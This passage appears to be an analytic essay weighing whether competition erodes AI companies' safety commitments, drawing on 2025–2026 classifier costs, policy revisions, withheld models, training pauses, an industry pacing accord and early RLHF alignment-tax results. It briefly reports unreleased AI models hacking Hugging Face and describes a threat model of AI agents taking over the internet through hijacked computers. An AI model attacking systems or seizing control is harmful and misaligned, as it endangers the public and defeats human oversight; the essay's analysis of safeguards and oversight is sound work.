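Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were part of a package called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which also included stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the package for models that might significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed this unilaterally and "at reasonable costs", and that some other companies had since added similar classifiers. *Responsible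 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, still committed Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones.

By then they had also become much cheaper to run. In January 2026 Anthropic described a second version that added about 1% to computing costs and refused about one harmless request in 2,000. Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. The first check screens every conversation and takes very little computation, reusing calculations the chatbot has already made. Only suspicious conversations go to a second classifier that needs more computation.

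Anthropic accepted the classifiers' large overhead and then reduced it, which counts against a strict version of the forecast. A company that expected customers to punish any large overhead would have dropped the classifiers or never adopted them. Anthropic also didn't fall behind its competitors. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 above every other public model.

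The case is still weaker than it looks. The 23.7% figure comes from a research version, and the classifiers that protected Opus 4 may have had a lower overhead. Anthropic announced a version with lower overhead only about eight months after releasing Opus 4, so it may never have carried an overhead above 10% for the full year that the threshold test requires. That test also requires two leading developers to carry such an overhead. On the unilateral test, some rivals adopted similar classifiers, which reduced any disadvantage Anthropic had.

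Suppose these doubts raise the probability of such an outcome to 0.4 if the forecast is true, compared with 0.7 if it is false. Someone who gave the forecast a 50% chance should then lower that to about 36%, a smaller drop than in the earlier, cleaner example.

The evidence for the design constraint is better. Anthropic's researchers treated the overhead as a problem to solve and cut it more than twentyfold in about a year. That made the safeguard easier to keep and easier for other companies to copy. But classifiers prevent misuse by customers and don't make a model's goals match its developers' goals, so the drop in their overhead is little evidence of how far the overhead of alignment in Christiano's sense can fall.

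### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that promises to take precautions later may spend nothing on them until it has to act, so it can easily weaken the promise without changing any safeguard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and to have them during development as well for a Critical model.

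OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* explains that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would no longer reduce it by much. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

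That last condition prevents the kind of undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but it allows a company to lower its safety standards almost to those of its least careful rival. If every careful company adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Its internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a special announcement when this affects the result. The clause is weak evidence for the forecast. OpenAI made its promise conditional because of rivals, but it has not visibly dropped a safeguard.

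Anthropic wrote in the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The explanation in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) closely resembles Christiano's 2017 argument. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors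 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to a prediction about its rivals, which makes it a "tracker" in Palacio-Vera's sense. Belief in something like Christiano's forecast helped produce the behavior he had predicted.

Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the security measures needed for more capable models might be impossible for one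 company to achieve.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force the company to take very expensive precautions or even pause. They were at first rather negative about the revision, but concluded that an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

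People also disagree about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy and had always said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. According to Williams and Freund, the original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

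This case is undecided under the rules of the unilateral test. The promise lasted 29 months, far more than a year, but Anthropic never had to carry it out, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. I think the case still supports the forecast fairly well, because Anthropic dropped the commitment as its models approached the point where it might become expensive, and publicly named competition as a reason. The main doubt is that Anthropic might have revised the policy even without rivals, because the thresholds were ambiguous.

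If the revision had a probability of 0.7 if the forecast is true and 0.45 if it is false, it would raise someone's belief in the forecast from 36%, the figure after accounting for the classifiers, to about 47%. With these made-up but reasonable numbers, Anthropic's two decisions nearly cancel out.

### Which of Anthropic's commitments survived

There are far too few cases to apply the gradient test across the industry, and their burdens, such as computing power, weeks of delay and lost customers, are hard to compare. But Anthropic sorted its own commitments in February 2026, so the test can be applied on a small scale within that company.

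| Measure | How burdensome it is | Anthropic's commitment since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers | Already in place at "reasonable costs" | Keep them whatever rivals do |
| A significantly better safeguard that a rival has introduced | No more costly for Anthropic than for the rival | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay a model |
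| Security strong enough to stop most state-backed theft of a model | Very hard for one company to achieve | Recommend it for the whole industry |
| Delaying a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Could stop development for an unknown time | Do it while Anthropic has a clear lead; if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, delay as needed to match them |

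The commitments become more conditional as they become more burdensome, which matches the forecast. The last row also resembles Christiano's remark that developers could tolerate some uncompetitiveness, roughly in line with their lead. The measures in the first and third rows partly address the same danger, theft of the model, so comparing them makes it somewhat easier to separate the effect of a measure's burden from the effect of its purpose.

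Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, though. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on an even higher level of security, designed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND's researchers called that level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company may therefore decline to promise it for reasons other than competition. The gradient was also mostly in written commitments, since Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

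They point out, however, that under the old policy Anthropic began with demanding requirements and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, which may be most of the time, the new policy doesn't require precautions that the old one did.

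Smaller changes attracted much less attention. Anthropic (2026) recorded in a public revision log that it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. The standard had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first had to meet it.

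An earlier entry in the log records that Anthropic, after finishing a round of dangerous-capability tests three days late, extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which may well be true. But less frequent testing also takes less staff time, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced the decision. If Anthropic had named competition as the reason, a scorer would count the change as support for the forecast.

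We know about these changes only because Anthropic publishes a log. A company that never published its testing schedule could test half as often without leaving any public record. The known cases therefore come mostly from companies that make detailed promises, and they probably understate how often other companies cut safety measures.

### Models held back in 2026

Not selling a finished model can be much more expensive than filtering its answers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, but didn't put it on general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model.

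Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to a group called Project Glasswing, whose members could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, reported that the group included about 50 organizations and that Anthropic was providing $100 million in usage credits and donating $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits average about $2 million per organization. They probably cost Anthropic less than their stated value, which is based on the price of the service rather than what it costs to run.

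The restriction also had commercial advantages. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on the fan site Claude Fast, lists partner prices of $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers as part of a wider pitch for its AI platform. A limited release can also ration scarce computing power, attract publicity and win over large customers. These benefits make the restriction a poor measure of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, though they don't show that its concern about hacking was insincere.

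Nine weeks later, according to the timeline on mythos.one, a personal website, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic explains in the notes to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more broadly. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were the same model with different safeguards. Fable refused high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passed them to a weaker Claude model, while Mythos handled more of them but was available only to vetted organizations.

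As with the classifiers, Anthropic began with an expensive restriction that affected nearly every possible customer, then replaced it with one that affected a small share of requests. For the unilateral test, nine weeks is too short to count as keeping a costly measure, but replacing it with a narrower safeguard isn't the same as dropping it. Mythos Preview also led the published benchmarks when Anthropic announced it. A developer that is ahead can wait a few weeks without losing its place, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were level with a rival. It is better evidence for the design constraint, since a more precise safeguard let the company sell the model.

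OpenAI faced a similar decision with its Astra model. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model and was pausing some work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model's development because of hacking risks.

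Eleven days later OpenAI added that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, and it had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause at the Critical level. Unreleased AI models had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the hack, but acknowledged that the hack had made them more urgent.

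OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not pause when OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because rivals might carry on.

This counts against the forecast, but only moderately, because the pause was short. If a model takes six months to develop, two weeks is about 8% of that time, slightly below the 10% needed to count as costly. By Christiano's rough estimate of how fast computing needs fall, a two-week delay is equivalent to less than 3% more computing. The pause may have set OpenAI back further, because Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes a statement from the company that its largest planned reinforcement learning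 run would stay on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. By mid-November OpenAI was already selling an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The monitoring may be a better test of the forecast than the pause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the additional computing for the monitoring at about 20%. If that figure applies to the models the monitoring protects, it is twice the level in the threshold test. If OpenAI keeps devoting that much computing to monitoring until August 2027 while a close rival does without it, that will be strong evidence against the forecast. If researchers greatly reduce the computing needed before then, the result will look more like that of Anthropic's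 classifiers. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the commitment that led to the pause may change.

The most expensive restrictions may be those on unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

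OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", citing a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. It didn't say how long the delay lasted, so outsiders can't compare it with the 10% threshold.

Both companies are holding back models, so neither is clearly bearing this cost alone. They may also be giving up less than it seems. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which brought the company prestige without a product launch. A company can also use its best model to write code and do research for the next one. If that speeds up its work more than the lost sales slow it down, withholding the model makes the company more competitive.

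Withholding a model from the public also doesn't remove the danger. The models that hacked Hugging Face had not been released either. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The most important precautions for such models are those companies take during training and internal use, where outsiders are least likely to notice if a company drops them.

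## Slowing down by agreement in 2026

The coordination test is whether costly safety measures last only where a rule also binds a developer's main rivals. By December 2026, the leading AI companies still had no such rule. But several of their leaders had publicly supported a joint slowdown, and Anthropic had begun to slow some of its work on its own.

### The calls for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for developers to pause together, and OpenAI replied that governments must set the rules. Governments may take a long time to do that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

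By late July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. About half of them worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned than those attackers, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

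He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

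Anthropic therefore promised to let outsiders watch its work, but did not yet promise to slow down. Amodei left slowing down to joint action, and wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Christiano's forecast also depends on whether rivals are bound by an agreement.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other companies' leaders answered within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through.

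In the statements Berkowitz quoted, none of the three named a speed, a date or any work their company would delay. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they only wanted rules that favored them, or publicity before the election.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies accepted four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that they promised to work to keep their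 systems from hacking others.

The accord covers most of the leading American developers, but it is voluntary and its reported terms do not limit the pace of development, so it is not the common rule that the coordination test requires. If the companies keep to it for years, they will have shown that they can sustain audits together, which is much easier than sustaining a delay. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

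OpenAI held its developer conference on the same day and announced many products, including a new personal assistant. Basu noted that the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It is therefore hard to say how much Altman gave up by postponing the share sale.

### What the companies did in the autumn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These releases show that the companies were still competing for customers, but they are a poor measure of how fast the companies were developing new models. A company may have trained much of a model before it decided to slow down, and it can sell finished models while it delays the next one.

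Amodei announced a delay of that kind on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", but listed several steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, including postponing the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the start of pretraining moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was unhappy with its progress on safety and security. In the meantime, the company had moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

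Amodei said no incident had forced the six-week delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the company has given up nearly half of that lead.

A six-week delay is about 23% of the development time for a model that takes six months. It would exceed the 10% needed to count as costly for any model that takes less than 60 weeks. The delay looks smaller when converted into computing power. It is equivalent to about 8% more computing by Christiano's 2021 estimate of how fast computing needs fall, though faster progress since then would raise that figure.

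After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei thought such waiting periods could keep AI from speeding up its own development uncontrollably. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its waiting period later.

Fourteen days is about 8% of a six-month development cycle, while 60 to 90 days is 33% to 49%. The version Anthropic adopted alone was therefore below the 10% threshold and much shorter than the one its chief executive, Amodei, preferred. That fits the forecast closely, although Amodei also called the shorter period experimental, and a company may reasonably start small with an untried rule.

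The waiting period probably sets Anthropic back even less than these percentages suggest. The company can still sell the new model during the 14 days, and its researchers can still use the previous one. The Straits Times cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about one week of progress if it gave up AI altogether for two weeks, and less if it gave up only the newest model.

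Anthropic kept its promise to admit evaluators, but competition limited what they could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely stated their main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. This is a reasonable precaution, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, but it means rivals have to trust METR's summary when they decide whether Anthropic is holding back.

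### Agreeing on what to slow

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of speed that companies can't easily evade. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss.

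Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a plan under which each company would adopt the same series of limits on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. The plan resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up in February, except that the companies would share the limits. A company that promised separately could still carry on when a rival crossed a limit early.

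OpenAI published its own measurements with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same hidden sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the companies had set limits 0.1 apart, OpenAI would have taken about four and a half years to move from one to the next at the old rate, and less than eight months at the new one. A six-week delay at the new rate holds back about as much progress as a ten-month delay did at the old one.

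Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a capability scale, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning.

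A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. The same objections apply to Anthropic's six-week delay. Anthropic moved some staff to security, but it could have used other staff and computers to improve its existing models or prepare a more efficient training run. An outsider would need to know how the company used its staff and computers before calling the delay a six-week slowdown.

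Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed limiting the computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. Their definition of this work has to be simple enough for experts to apply consistently and has to hold up even if companies relabel their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The strictest version would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no computing power for safety research.

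The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan was a small act of coordination. Pachocki acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for making a real sacrifice. Anthropic followed within two weeks, though no law required either company to publish. Publishing a graph is a far smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but companies that share such information can more easily check whether others are slowing down.

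### Binding rivals by law

Amodei's second essay proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control of the pace of development. He wanted it to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied could still be sued for harm they had carelessly caused.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. The publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would slow companies down. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before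 releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would stop a company from gaining customers by releasing a model before its safety checks were complete. It would do less about a company that kept its best model internal and used it to build the next one, the process that worried Amodei most. A limit on the growth of capabilities could cover internal use too, if regulators found a good way to measure that growth.

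Most of the SAFE AI Act would come into force 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet was for March to September 2027, so voluntary restraint would have to cover the gap even if the bill passed quickly.

### Why leaders asked for joint action

Amodei's appeal can easily be read as an admission that Christiano was right. He committed Anthropic to evaluators on its own, but asked for coordination before larger sacrifices. Anthropic also published measures of its own pace in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its AI research AI performs and how it divides its computing power. It wrote that it would expect these numbers to shift if there were coordination on slowing down, so it evidently expected to behave differently if its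 rivals were bound to slow down too.

However, a developer's call for a common rule doesn't by itself show that it couldn't bear the losses from acting alone. A developer willing to accept any loss would also ask for joint action, because its own restraint doesn't prevent other companies from building dangerous systems. If Anthropic stopped training models tomorrow, one of those systems could still take over the internet.

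Such a call might have a probability of 0.8 if the forecast is true and 0.7 if it is false. Someone who gave the forecast a 47% chance after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause would then raise that only to about 50%.

The six-week delay, however, is hard to reconcile with a prediction that competition always wins, because Anthropic slowed part of its work while its main rivals had made no matching commitment. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also argued that competition can reward restraint, because companies compete for staff as well as customers. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he said those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practices.

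In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked this mechanism but worried that applicants might praise a practice mainly to please Anthropic. He also pointed out that Anthropic speeds up the race for more powerful AI to lead on safety, and he considered its best practices badly inadequate. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

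The delay is still modest evidence against the forecast, because Anthropic was ahead when it announced the delay. The probability of the delay might be 0.35 if the forecast is true and 0.5 if it is false, which would bring belief in the forecast back down from 50% to about 42%. A six-month delay by a company level with its rivals would justify a much larger change.

Sceptics attribute the same events to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A shared slowdown could preserve the leader's position. Karpf also doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Berkowitz suggested another motive, that companies might accept some restraint to avoid harsher rules. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans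 said it would be good to slow AI development.

If companies wanted only publicity, we would expect them to make statements and avoid sacrifices. Musk's, Altman's and Hassabis's replies fit that pattern better than Anthropic's delay does. But investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although many other things can move a share price. A company can want both safety and good publicity, and a delay that reassures customers, regulators and investors may cost it less than the length of the delay suggests.

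### Developers outside the agreement

Even a binding agreement among American companies would leave out capable developers elsewhere. Chinese companies, which are some months behind the American leaders, make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects will overtake them.

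If American companies are six months ahead and agree to advance at half their previous speed, while Chinese developers advance at the Americans' old speed, the lead is gone after a year. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. This assumes that the Chinese developers don't slow down as well, but they might if they had been relying on the American companies' discoveries.

The lead can also grow if China gets less computing power. Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones because the United States fails to close gaps in its controls on computing. Amodei's second essay supports export controls as well as talks with China, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose. Export controls could give American companies more time to be careful, but they could also make China less willing to join an agreement.

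The Toda Peace Institute objected to advanced economies writing the rules and then presenting them to everyone else. It argued that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in making, and that risks as large as those Amodei describes can't be managed within one group of democracies. In November, Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which may help after an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

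Open-weight models make the problem harder because no later agreement can recall copies people have already downloaded. An American company that delays a model may also lose customers to a free one that is nearly as good. Some Chinese developers may count as close rivals in the unilateral test. If American companies sustained a costly slowdown for a year under a domestic law while those developers went ahead, the forecast would look too pessimistic, even though the American companies had bound one another.

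### A delay that would decide the matter

The coordination test is still undecided because nobody can yet compare costly measures under a binding rule with costly measures that one company takes on alone. The six-week delay is a single event, and the 14-day wait is too short to count as costly.

A longer waiting period would be a better test. Suppose Anthropic raised it to the 60 days that Amodei recommended, applied it to every frontier model for a year, and let evaluators confirm that it hadn't moved the same research to another model or stage of training. If OpenAI or another capable rival had no such wait that year, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. If Anthropic shortened the wait and blamed competitors, that would be strong evidence for the forecast. If Anthropic lengthened the wait only after a law bound its rivals, and then kept it, that would closely match Christiano's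 reasoning about coordination.

The first opportunity comes in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start pretraining the model it postponed. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. By January, Anthropic may know whether its rivals have waited too.

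## How a research standard is judged, and the record of this one

Unlike a forecast, a design constraint doesn't turn out right or wrong, but four questions can help us judge whether adopting it was a good idea. Can anyone meet the standard? Did it help researchers tell good proposals from bad ones before anyone had built them? Did developers use the methods that researchers designed to meet it? What did researchers give up by following it?

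Most of the evidence comes from RLHF, because Christiano helped to invent it in the same year that he set out the standard.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude. A reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to rate all of it would be too expensive.

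In their method, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every moment a score. If the scores in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, without needing a person to score its behavior. But people have to keep comparing new clips as the agent improves. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

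The researchers measured these agents against others trained on the true score, much as Christiano wanted to compare an aligned system with its unaligned benchmark. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched the benchmark on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. Even with simulated feedback, which contained no human mistakes, the agents scored lower than the benchmark on Breakout and Space Invaders. But the method could also teach tasks for which nobody had written a score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

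People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. For one Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and human labor about $36 at the US minimum wage. They hoped eventually to make learning from human preferences "no more difficult than learning it from a programmatic reward signal", which is close to Christiano's definition of competitive.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike were again co-authors. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked answers from the resulting models. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to score well on it.

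The table gives the computing power for the largest version. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating example answers | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

These figures leave out staff, contractors and failed experiments. Leike's rough guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, includes them. Most of the expense therefore seems to have come from working out what to do, which would also explain why OpenAI expected to cut the process from nine months to three for a later model.

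In return, OpenAI got a much better product. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, though the test prompts came mostly from people who had been trying earlier versions of InstructGPT, so the comparison may have favored it. The contractors preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3 because it was more likely to do what people asked, which doesn't mean that it knew more.

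Ouyang and his co-authors judged their method by the standard, writing that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They called RLHF a low-tax technique, although InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

### Whether anyone can meet the standard

Two sets of experiments at Anthropic suggested that the performance tax might disappear as models grew. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried a simpler method than RLHF. They put 14 made-up conversations with a helpful, honest assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. The added text made small models worse at other tasks, probably because it confused them, while large models did about as well as they did without it.

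Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern with RLHF. Small models did worse on standard tests after the training, a loss the researchers called a severe "alignment tax". But models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and equally well when given a few. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code. The researchers concluded that developers had little reason to release a model without alignment training.

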